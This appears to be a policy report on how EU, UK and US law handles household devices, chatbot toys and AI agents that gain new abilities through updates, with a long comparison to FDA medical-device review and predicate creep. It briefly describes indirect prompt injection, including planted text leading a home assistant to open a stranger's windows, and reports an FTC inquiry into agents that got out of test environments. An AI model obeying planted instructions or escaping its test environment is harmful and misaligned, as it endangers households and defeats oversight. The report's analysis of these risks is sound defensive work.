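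Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" from. Google instead repeats a cycle of looking for new attacks, generating variations on them and retraining its defences. Gavish says that training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring planted instructions, but gives no success rates. The tests covered office software, so they provide only indirect evidence about household products.

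Fixed rules outside the model are easier to check. Zhou proposes ranking actions by risk, from answering questions through lighting and heating to cameras and door locks, and requiring stronger permission at each level. HearthNet, one system in the review, gives an agent permission for a limited time and rejects commands that arrive late. But people who have to confirm every light will stop using the assistant or start saying yes without thinking, so makers have to reserve confirmation for riskier actions. Kata asks for confirmation when two devices have the same name, which prevents mistakes but would not stop a planted command that named the right device.

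### Chatbot toys

Talking dolls have been sold for decades, but the older ones play a fixed set of recorded lines, and a parent or inspector can listen to all of them. A toy with a language model composes its answers, and it may also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the child. It looks like the older product and is sold alongside it, but is much harder to test. A tester would have to talk to it for hours, and the results would apply only to the model it was running at the time, which could soon change.

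American toy law was not designed for language-model agents. The outside laboratories that test toys look for hazards such as small parts, lead and sharp edges. Steinberg (2025) argues in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no framework for judging psychological risks. Toymakers must retest a toy after a material change, but this would not address those risks. If a maker replaced the language model a teddy bear uses, the bear would pass the same tests as before because its seams and eyes would be unchanged.

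The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but Steinberg points out that it does not regulate what a toy says to them. Past disputes over connected toys were also mostly about data. Hello Barbie recorded children's voices and sent them to outside companies. In 2017 Germany banned a doll called My Friend Cayla as an illegal surveillance device, and within months the FTC made clear that COPPA applied to connected toys. In 2025 the FTC settled with the Chinese toymaker Apitor over data.

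Lawmakers were still focused on data when Steinberg wrote in September 2025. COPPA 2.0, a bill in Congress, would extend protection to teenagers up to 16, ban targeted advertising to them and require tools for deleting data. Steinberg wanted further measures, including labels on children's products that contain AI and standards for how those products behave. He suggested the EU AI Act as a model for risk-based regulation.

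Steinberg's case for urgency is weaker than the legal analysis. It relies partly on a 2024 study in which children aged three to six were more likely to trust a friendly robot than a human. This finding is a reason to care whether a toy's answers are true and suitable, but it does not show that chatbot toys harm children. A toy that patiently answers a four-year-old's questions about dinosaurs could be good for the child, but the required safety tests cannot distinguish it from a bad one.

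Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 to develop interactive toys. Steinberg expected that protocols such as MCP might spread from chatbots to toys and wearable devices. A toy that could call tools could also be manipulated by planted text, and its user would be unlikely to notice anything odd.

### Who answers for an agent

The FTC's current position is that companies are responsible for what their agents do. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said this at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Ferguson objected to language that treats agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid blame. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His remarks were not a formal rule, but they came from the head of the agency that would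 bring the cases.

Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws, because existing consumer protection and product liability laws apply. Like the Illinois biometric act, those laws cover abilities added after a product is sold as well as those it was sold with.

However, FTC enforcement mostly happens after something has gone wrong. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the law requires proof of substantial injury, and the agency later cancelled the order. Under the same reasoning, the FTC would be unlikely to act against a smart speaker merely because it had gained risky abilities. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but it reportedly mainly concerns agents that got out of test environments, not household products.

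Comparing an agent to a tool works best when a company instructs its own agent. In the window attack, the owner asked about meetings, a stranger wrote the instruction, Google supplied the assistant, and another company may have made the window motor. Home MCP could also involve the developer of an outside agent. The stranger is the most to blame but the hardest to find, so the practical question is which company should have prevented the attack.

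Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that criminal hacking laws fit autonomous agents poorly, because the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. This matters most when an agent breaks into a computer by mistake. It may be less of a problem for attacks on the home, since a person who plants text to make an agent open someone's windows clearly intends that result.

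Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. For a household agent, a useful log would also include the text the agent read just before it acted. Without that text, an owner who came home to find the windows open might see only a valid command from their own account in the log.

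## When the law treats an updated product as a new one

Before anything goes wrong, the law can make a company reassess its product when an update adds an ability. In the European Union, the main test is whether the update is a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. No update can trigger a new assessment under the Act until December 2027, but companies are already designing the televisions and speakers that the Act will cover.

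The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 examples, on 27 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will use the guidance as their reference, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

### The test for a substantial modification

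Under Article 3(30) of the Act, a change to a product already on the market is substantial if it does either of two things:

- it affects whether the product meets the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements;
- it changes the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the manufacturer designed and assessed the product.

In recital 39, the European Union explained when a software update makes a product count as new. The update must change the intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, change the nature of the hazard, or raise the level of cybersecurity risk. The manufacturer must also make the updated version available on the market, whether or not it charges for it.

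Most routine updates are not substantial modifications under this test. A security update that only reduces risk doesn't count, and adding a language or a set of icons generally doesn't either. Recital 39 is stricter about new features because they typically give attackers more ways in. A manufacturer can't avoid the test by putting a new feature in the same update as a security fix.

The size of the update does not matter. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the example of a feature that keeps users logged in, which is a small convenience but may expose new login data to theft. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a security update may also count if it substantially changes where data goes, or adds an interface that outsiders can reach, in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.

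A manufacturer must reassess a substantially modified product but need not repeat tests on aspects that the update doesn't change, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If an outside body took part in the original assessment, the manufacturer should tell it about any change that might be substantial. Most products involve no outside body, so the manufacturer alone decides whether an update is substantial. An authority can later disagree, and breaching the essential requirements can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives manufacturers good reason to take the decision seriously, but they still save time and money by deciding that an update is not substantial.

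### A television that gains control of the home

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) apply the test for substantial modification to a smart television that goes on sale in mid-2027, a few months before the Act's product requirements start. In 2028 the manufacturer fixes a bug that makes apps crash. The fix is not a substantial modification, so the television stays outside those requirements. In 2029 another update lets the television control smart-home systems. That update changes the television's original intended functions, so it is a substantial modification and the manufacturer has to bring the television into compliance.

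Less of the television has to comply under the final guidance than under the draft. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), would have required the manufacturer of an older product to comply with the entire Act. Under the final guidance, only the substantially modified part has to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). In the example, that part would be the new smart-home controls, not the television's web browser or streaming apps.

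The Coalition, an industry group, had asked for this change because it was concerned that a security update to an older product could trigger duties for the whole product. That concern is sensible, since a company might leave a security flaw unfixed if fixing it meant redesigning a television from 2027. But Orrick describes the relief as covering substantial modifications of older products in general, so it makes new features cheaper as well as repairs. The Commission could have limited the relief to security updates and kept the full duty for features such as smart-home control.

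The narrower duty could leave a gap. An intruder could get into the television through its old browser and then use the new controls to open the front door. A careful manufacturer would consider this when assessing the controls, since their security depends on the software around them, but a less careful one could argue that the browser is not part of the modification. The question will matter into the 2030s because many televisions sold before December 2027 will still be in use.

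A new ability does not necessarily extend a product's period of security support. According to SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the original period generally continues if an update adds functions without lengthening the product's life or changing what users expect. A television sold in 2028 with support until 2035 could gain control of a door lock in 2033 and have only two years of security updates left.

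### Planned features and small steps

According to SKW Schwarz, even a significant expansion of a product's functions need not be a substantial modification if the manufacturer included it in the original development and risk assessment. Suppose two companies sell the same television and later send the same update for smart-home control. If the first company planned the feature and assessed its risks before launch and the second did not, only the second company's update would be a substantial modification.

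This makes sense for security, because the first company has already assessed the risks. It does little for buyers, because the risk assessment is in technical documentation that authorities can demand but customers normally never see. For example, if the Act had applied to the Nest Secure alarm and Google had assessed its hidden microphone before launch, Google might have been able to turn the alarm into a voice assistant 18 months later without a new assessment.

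The March draft contained no rule for adding up a series of small updates. Orrick, Addleshaw Goddard, SKW Schwarz and SCHUTZWERK do not mention one in their accounts of the final guidance either. How the test treats capability creep therefore depends on what each update is compared against.

Recital 39 refers to the manufacturer's *initial* risk assessment, which suggests comparing the updated product with the product as first assessed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 12 updates raises the risk of a break-in by 5%. The total increase is

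1.05¹² − 1 ≈ 0.80

or about 80%. Measured against the initial assessment, this should count at some point, even if no single update seems important. However, manufacturers must also keep the risk assessment up to date, and it is natural to compare each new version with the one before it. A company that did only that would see a 5% increase 12 times.

SCHUTZWERK recommends checking before each release which interfaces, data flows and permissions have changed, and whether the product's risk assessment is still accurate. The second check could catch the combined effect, but only if someone looks at the product as a whole. Under the wording of recital 39, even a small increase in risk could count, but manufacturers will probably use the guidance's less demanding standard, which SKW Schwarz summarises as a significant change in how likely or damaging an attack would be. That would make gradual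 increases easier to miss.

The test would still cover many of the changes to the speaker described at the start of this report, if the updates came after December 2027 and the maker had not planned them. Voice commands give outsiders a new way to instruct the speaker. Links to the lights and the lock let an intruder do more damage, and a language-model agent may make the speaker depend on another company. Each of these changes could well be substantial by itself. Recognising breaking glass is a harder case, because it adds an inference but perhaps no new interface.

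Adding face recognition to a doorbell would be more likely to make it count as a new product than adding glass detection, because stolen face templates could do more harm than a stolen list of motion alerts. If it did count, the new assessment would still cover only how well the company protects the templates.

### Core functionality decides the class

A substantial modification leads to another assessment, but not necessarily a stricter one, because the review tier still depends on the product's core functionality. Orrick describes this as the main features or technical capabilities a product needs to fulfil its intended purpose, which authorities can work out from its advertising, technical documentation and conditions of use.

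Springlex's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a copy of the official list, includes two categories that fit abilities televisions are gaining. One covers home assistants that respond to ordinary-language requests by controlling connected devices or giving access to other services. The other covers door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms, and hardware and software that centrally control them. A television could gain all of these abilities and stay in the default tier.

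The rule is easy to defend because almost every phone and television contains parts that resemble an important product, and sending them all to an outside body would create long queues with little benefit for many of them. But a television that can unlock the door is as useful to a burglar as a speaker that can, even though the speaker falls under stricter rules.

Advertising could eventually change a product's class. If a manufacturer began selling its television mainly as the control centre of the home, an authority could argue that the television's core functionality had changed. How the manufacturer charges for a feature might also matter because, according to Orrick, a module that customers can buy or subscribe to separately is a product in its own right. A home assistant that runs on the television might therefore be in class I if it is a paid add-on, but not if it is included with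 the television.

Even in class I, a manufacturer that applies recognised standards can avoid an outside examination. Orrick explains that the standard need only cover the core functionality, as long as the manufacturer takes extra measures against the other risks. A speaker could therefore gain many abilities without an outsider having to examine them.

No such standard was officially recognised when the guidance came out, but one for home assistants is in development. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft from April, includes access controls for functions that can cause harm, permissions that users can revoke and a way to stop the device recording. It also requires checks on data from outside, though ordinary input checks won't be enough to stop planted instructions from influencing an agent.

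### When the new ability runs on a server

Many of the abilities described so far run on remote servers, and the Act covers such software only if it meets three conditions. According to SCHUTZWERK, the software must process data remotely, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have developed it or be responsible for its development. The function need not be a core one. A television maker's own voice assistant would normally meet all three conditions, even if it ran on rented servers.

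The third condition is much less certain if the assistant uses another firm's language model. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a standard storage service from an outside provider, which is normally not part of the product, though the manufacturer must still assess it as something the product's security depends on. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model that any company can rent would probably not be part of the product, while a model that the television maker commissioned might be.

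| Where the new ability runs | Is it part of the product? | What follows if the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| On the television or speaker | Yes | The manufacturer applies the test to the update |
| On the manufacturer's own software in the cloud | Yes, if a function depends on it | The manufacturer applies the test, even if nothing on the device changes |
| On another firm's model, built for the manufacturer | Probably, if the manufacturer is responsible for its development | As for its own software |
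| On another firm's general-purpose model | Probably not | The manufacturer reviews the risk, but has no clear duty to treat the product as new |

Suppose a television maker sends an update that lets the set use an outside model to control the lights. The software that contacts the model and carries out its commands is part of the television. The connection adds an external dependency and may allow new kinds of attack, so the update is probably a substantial modification unless the manufacturer planned for it. A year later, the supplier replaces the model with one much better at planning sequences of actions. The television's own software has not changed, so there may be nothing to trigger the test.

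The manufacturer would still have to account for the new model, because it must keep its risk assessment current and exercise due diligence over the components it integrates. It also controls which commands the television will accept, so it could require confirmation before any command unlocks a door. But it may not know that the model has changed. The EU's AI Act helps a little. Since August 2025, it has required developers that release new general-purpose models to give companies building on them up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limits, though the television's owner has no similar right.

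Alexa+ would be a mixed case because Anthropic supplies some of its models. Amazon is responsible for the overall service and the speaker needs it, so most of it is probably part of the product. Google's Home MCP is harder to classify because the owner chooses the outside agent, such as Claude. Google's own connection to the home may well be covered, but Google did not develop Claude and is not responsible for it. A change to Claude would therefore probably not count in law as modifying a Nest doorbell, even if it made the doorbell's footage much more revealing.

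### Product safety law and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity. The General Product Safety Regulation covers a consumer product's other safety risks where no more specific EU law does. It has applied since December 2024, and the Commission issued guidelines on it in November 2025, according to Murphy-O'Connor's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Product Safety Regulation*.

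Under this Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. This definition determines when someone other than the manufacturer, such as a company that sells modified televisions, takes on the manufacturer's duties. The original manufacturer must make sure its products are safe in any case, and its analysis must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant.

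This is closer to a review of capabilities than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, and it may cover more kinds of harm. The Regulation's recitals mention risks to mental health from connected products, especially for children, so an authority could ask whether a talking toy's new personality is good for a four-year-old. But the manufacturer analyses the risks itself, and the Regulation requires no outside examination before sale. How much it protects against harmful conversation depends on authorities testing toys already on the market.

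The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk AI systems. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in its first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in advance.

Few household speakers or televisions are likely to face this test under the rules on AI in products. Those rules apply only when the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires an outside assessment. Even on the Act's original timetable, they would not take effect until August 2027, so they do not apply in December 2026. After they take effect, they usually won't cover a speaker that its manufacturer can declare compliant without an outside assessment.

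Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or other groups to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. Since August 2026, companies have had to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Like the Illinois biometric act, these rules apply whether a talking toy had its language model from the start or gained it in an update.

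### Data-protection assessments

Data-protection law comes closest to covering the inference entry in a capability profile. In the EU and the UK, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plan how to reduce the risks. It must review the assessment if the risk changes.

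A doorbell that starts to recognise faces would almost certainly need an assessment, whether or not it counted as a new product. The assessment would have to consider couriers as well as the owner. If the company found a high risk that it could not reduce, it would have to consult the regulator before introducing the feature. The UK regulator's 2026 guidance on smart devices applies this general law to connected home products, so British manufacturers have less excuse for treating a new feature as only a technical matter.

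The company still carries out the assessment itself and normally does not have to publish it. The duty applies only if the company decides why and how to use the data. If a model inside the speaker draws conclusions from household sounds and never sends them to the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have no such duty. Local processing protects owners from the company, but it could also mean that nobody has to assess what the device infers about their guests.

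The owner might have to follow data-protection law instead. The law exempts purely household activities, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a home camera filming a public street fell outside the exemption. A family with a video doorbell might therefore have legal duties towards people on the pavement. Few families could do a proper impact assessment of face recognition, and only the manufacturer knows how the model works.

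### The position in the United States

The United States has precise rules for changes to certified radio equipment, but they cover radio characteristics rather than AI abilities. The Federal Communications Commission divides permitted changes into three classes. A company can make a change without filing anything if it does not worsen the radio characteristics originally reported. If the change does worsen them but the equipment stays within the legal limits, the company must file test results. The third class covers software that changes the frequencies, modulation or power of certain transmitters beyond what was approved. Some larger changes need a new certification.

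An update that increased a speaker's transmitting power could therefore require a filing, while one that let it recognise a child's voice would not, which makes sense for an agency that prevents radio interference.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission looks for risks of death, injury and serious or frequent illness. In a 2018 notice about connected products, it recognised that a safe product could become hazardous through a malicious, incorrect or careless change to its software. An update that let an oven switch itself on would be a clear example. The agency also said in the notice that it did not regard privacy and data security as product hazards for it to address. A speaker that gained the ability to eavesdrop would be outside its remit unless somebody could get hurt.

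The agency's closest equivalent to the substantial-modification test is the rule on retesting children's products after a material change, which is one that could affect whether the product meets the children's safety rules.

| Law | When a change matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (product rules from December 2027) | It affects compliance with security requirements or changes the intended purpose | The manufacturer; an authority can disagree later |
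| General Product Safety Regulation | It affects safety, was not foreseen, and creates or increases a risk | The manufacturer or whoever changes the product; then an authority |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | It was not planned, and affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider, sometimes with an outside body |
| EU and UK data-protection law | It is likely to create a high risk for people, or changes a risk already assessed | The organisation responsible for the data; sometimes the regulator |
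| US radio rules | It changes how the equipment transmits | The company; a certification body reviews some changes |
| US rules for children's products | It could affect compliance with a children's safety rule | The manufacturer or importer, using an outside laboratory |

In almost every row, the company that wants to release the update decides first whether the change matters. Medical devices and cars have stricter rules for some software changes. For household products, the main outside pressure is the risk of a later investigation by authorities or a lawsuit.

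### Liability for what an update adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases the pressure from lawsuits. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Courts must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product was defective. These include the effect of the product's ability to learn or gain features after sale, its possible effects on other products used with it, and the safety-related cybersecurity rules that apply to it. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a speaker was safe because it could only play music when it left the factory.

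The Directive also removes an older defence for products that the manufacturer continues to control. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. Under the new Directive, as the European Commission explains, the manufacturer is liable for defects that an update introduces and for those caused by its failure to provide one. Without the second rule, a company could reduce its liability by abandoning its products.

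Suppose a speaker sold in 2027 receives an update that lets its agent control an electric heater. The agent misinterprets a request, leaves the heater on all night and starts a fire. The owner could claim for injuries and damage to the home if the speaker was not as safe as people were entitled to expect. Neither side would first have to settle whether the update was a substantial modification, but the answer could affect the deadline, because such a modification restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims.

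A speaker sold in 2021 normally stays under the previous law, but a later substantial modification might bring it under the new one. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to argue that their updates are minor, even where the Cyber Resilience Act would require little of them.

Liability is a useful addition to these tests because a court looks at the product as it was when it caused harm, so spreading changes over many small updates gives the manufacturer no special protection. But the Directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. A passer-by whose face a doorbell scans has no claim under the Directive for the privacy violation alone, unless it leads to one of these kinds of damage. The Directive therefore does little about many of the new uses for sensors.

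### The British view that existing rules are often enough

Research by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services for the UK's product safety office found limited evidence of concrete harm and concluded that existing rules are sufficient for many AI products. The case for existing rules is convincing for familiar physical dangers. A heater that starts a fire is unsafe whether the cause is a loose wire or a language model, and an authority can order a recall without a special law on agents. New rules would also impose costs, especially on small companies that make products with simple and predictable AI.

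The finding is weaker for products that change a great deal after sale. Great Britain still relies mainly on general safety regulations from 2005, which, unlike the newer EU Regulation, do not mention evolving or learning functions. Their wording is broad enough to cover a dangerous update, but it gives manufacturers less warning to consider future abilities. The limited evidence of harm may also reflect that owners rarely notice new inferences and authorities mostly respond to injuries. This evidence is therefore a much better argument against rushing into new physical safety rules than for the claim that existing law handles privacy or manipulation.

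Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, courts consider what people could expect when the producer supplied the product, and the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. If the same update caused fires in two identical new speakers, one in Dublin and one in London, the owner in Dublin would probably have the easier claim. British law could change, because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update product rules through regulations, and the Law Commission of England and Wales has taken on a review of product liability.

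## Medical devices and cars, where software changes are reviewed

Suppose a law requires a review whenever an update makes a product more than 10% riskier than the previous version. The maker sends ten updates, and each raises the risk by exactly 10%. None of them needs a review, but together they multiply the risk by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the law compared each update with the first version instead, the second update would exceed the limit, because two successive 10% increases make a total increase of 21% (1.1² = 1.21).

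Comparing each update with the previous version hides how much the product has changed in total. If every update is instead compared with one fixed version, the product stays over the limit after the second update, so even a new set of icons would need a review.

A reasonable compromise is to compare each update with the last reviewed version. Suppose each update adds 3% to the risk. Three updates add about 9%, and the fourth brings the total to nearly 13%, which triggers a review. If the reviewer accepts the product, that version becomes the new baseline. After 12 updates the risk has risen by 43%, which is still a lot, but a reviewer has seen the whole product three times and could have refused it each time.

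American rules for medical devices follow roughly this pattern, though without the percentages.

### When a changed medical device needs a new review

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States, such as infusion pumps, reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. High-risk devices are meant to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data.

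A maker that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance before selling the changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new submission, and neither does one that only returns the device to its cleared specification. For anything else, the maker asks three questions:

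- Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control?
- Does it require a new or altered safeguard to prevent serious harm?
- Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the maker probably has to submit the device again. Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment.

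Nobody can reliably put a percentage on the risk of a software change, and the FDA does not ask makers to. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, so statistics on how often parts wear out don't apply. If a maker cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, then under the FDA's guidance it should judge the risk by severity alone.

The guidance also covers small changes that add up. A maker that introduces several changes at once should assess each one separately and then all of them together. Each time it changes the device, it should compare the result with the most recently cleared version, and submit the device again once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. The submission should also describe relevant smaller changes made since that clearance, so the reviewer can see how much the device has changed.

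Several small software updates could together make an infusion pump's blocked-tube alarm less effective. One might make the alarm quieter at night, another might make the pump wait a little longer before sounding it, and a third might send it to a nurse's phone instead of the pump's speaker. A company might defend each change by itself, but a blocked tube could go unnoticed for much longer than it would have with the pump that regulators cleared.

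The maker still decides whether its change crosses the threshold, as most makers of household products do under European law. But it must document its changes, and an FDA inspector can demand the records. The main difference is that the maker compares the changed device with a version that an outsider has examined, and most household products have no such version.

The rule covers improvements as well as risks, so a company that changes a device to significantly improve patients' results will probably need a new clearance. This makes sense because a company can be wrong about what helps, but patients may have to wait for a better device.

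### Changes approved in advance

Waiting for review is a particular problem for makers of devices that use AI, because they often want to retrain a model when they get new data. American law therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA examines along with the device. The plan covers the intended modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each, though some modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

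Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might say that it will add support for a third brand if the software reaches a stated accuracy on 500 new scans. Once the software passes, the company can release the update. Looking for tumours as well would be outside the plan, so the company would have to apply the ordinary test to that change.

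Manufacturers will also benefit from planning ahead under European cybersecurity law, but a television maker normally keeps its advance assessment in its own files, while the FDA reads the plan and can reject it. The American system's weak point is that the FDA approves the test for an update but doesn't have to see the result before release. If the 500 test scans came from one hospital with unusually good equipment, the software could pass and still perform badly elsewhere.

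The law behind these plans guards against drift. If another company later uses the brain-scan software as its predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any of the planned changes.

### Drift from one device to the next

That safeguard matters because most clearances depend on an earlier device, which may have depended on an even earlier one. The baseline can therefore drift across products even if every maker follows the rules for its own device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use the term "predicate creep" for a series of clearances in which each device differs slightly from the one before, but the last differs greatly from the first.

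The best-known case is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices.

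DePuy had justified the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size by pointing to earlier devices. No earlier device had combined all three features, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an account by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but the chain of comparisons led back to three hips from before 1976, when the modern rules began. Those hips had long since gone out of use because so many of them needed further surgery.

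A loophole is partly to blame. Congress had intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, the stricter procedure, and in 1990 it told the FDA to finish moving them to it. At the end of 2012, companies could still use 510(k) for 19 types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hips. The FDA did not require premarket approval for these hips until 2016. The case is therefore stronger evidence against leaving a temporary exception open for decades than against comparing moderate-risk devices with one another.

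Surgeons use surgical mesh to support weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors spread over about seven generations. Together, the new meshes traced back to 400 earlier devices, and 97% of the devices descended from six meshes sold before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the researchers found no publicly available clinical data for any of the 11.

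Makers had recalled three of the 400 ancestors because of flaws in their design or materials. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable predicate, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three. This sounds alarming, but a large family tree makes such a link quite likely. If someone picked 33 ancestors at random from the 400, the chance of including at least one of the three recalled meshes would be

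1 − (367/400 × 366/399 × 365/398) ≈ 23%

The actual figure is lower. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that a link does not show that the new mesh inherited the flaw. The same caution applies to *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*, which found that 32 of 51 recent hip devices had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design problem.

A direct link to a recalled predicate seems to be better evidence of a problem than a distant ancestor is. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3% of devices cleared through 510(k) relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and researchers have found an association between citing a recalled predicate and a later recall.

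Pelvic mesh shows how a small technical difference can hide a large change in use. The ProteGen sling, the predicate for later pelvic meshes, had itself used Mersilene as a predicate, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. But Mersilene was a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. Meshes made of nearly identical material can behave very differently in different parts of the body. After many women suffered lasting complications, the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into the high-risk class in 2016 and in 2019 ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it.

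Tracing a device's ancestry by hand is slow, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for a quicker warning sign. The FDA gives each device a product code that reflects its technology and use, so a clearance may deserve a closer look if the new device's code differs from its predicate's. They tested this only on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices with 15 different codes in its ancestry, including a surgical sponge and part of an operating table. The result shows that the robot combined many kinds of device, but not that the combination made it unsafe.

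AI devices are now forming their own chains of predicates, the earlier devices to which new ones are compared for clearance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. These had 141 different main predicates, 50 of which were not identifiably AI products. Some AI devices were therefore cleared by comparison with products that worked in another way. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of intensive-care devices, found that most differences from the predicate were small, such as an improved model or a new source of data, but a few predicates were for different medical conditions, body parts or types of image.

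Household products have no formal chain of this kind, because a television maker does not have to cite an earlier television. Buyers and reviewers informally compare this year's television with last year's, and a set with a camera and a language-model agent can seem like a modest improvement on one with a camera and a voice assistant.

### The boundary with wellness products

Some wearable devices can avoid these rules altogether. Under a 2016 American law, software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device rules against low-risk products for general wellness. This policy covers step counters but not blood-pressure monitors for patients.

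In 2025 the fitness-band maker WHOOP offered a new feature, Blood Pressure Insights, that estimated the wearer's blood pressure once a day from heart rate and blood-flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP presented this as wellness information. In July the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) told the company that it was selling an unauthorised medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. The agency also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights".

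The FDA argued that the feature was not low risk either. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading from the band may reassure someone who has it. If a doctor then measures a high value, doctor and patient may both attribute it to nerves, and the patient may go without treatment that could prevent a stroke. The company refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

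In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a consultant to device companies, thought the FDA's theory went too far. By the same logic, a bathroom scale would be a medical device because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. Karow was also critical of WHOOP, which calibrated its "wellness" feature with a medical blood-pressure cuff and sold the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical.

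The bathroom scale comparison is a good objection to the agency's wording, but it does not address the agency's point about harm. People can usually tell if a scale is wildly wrong, while someone with untreated high blood pressure may feel fine and have no reason to doubt the band.

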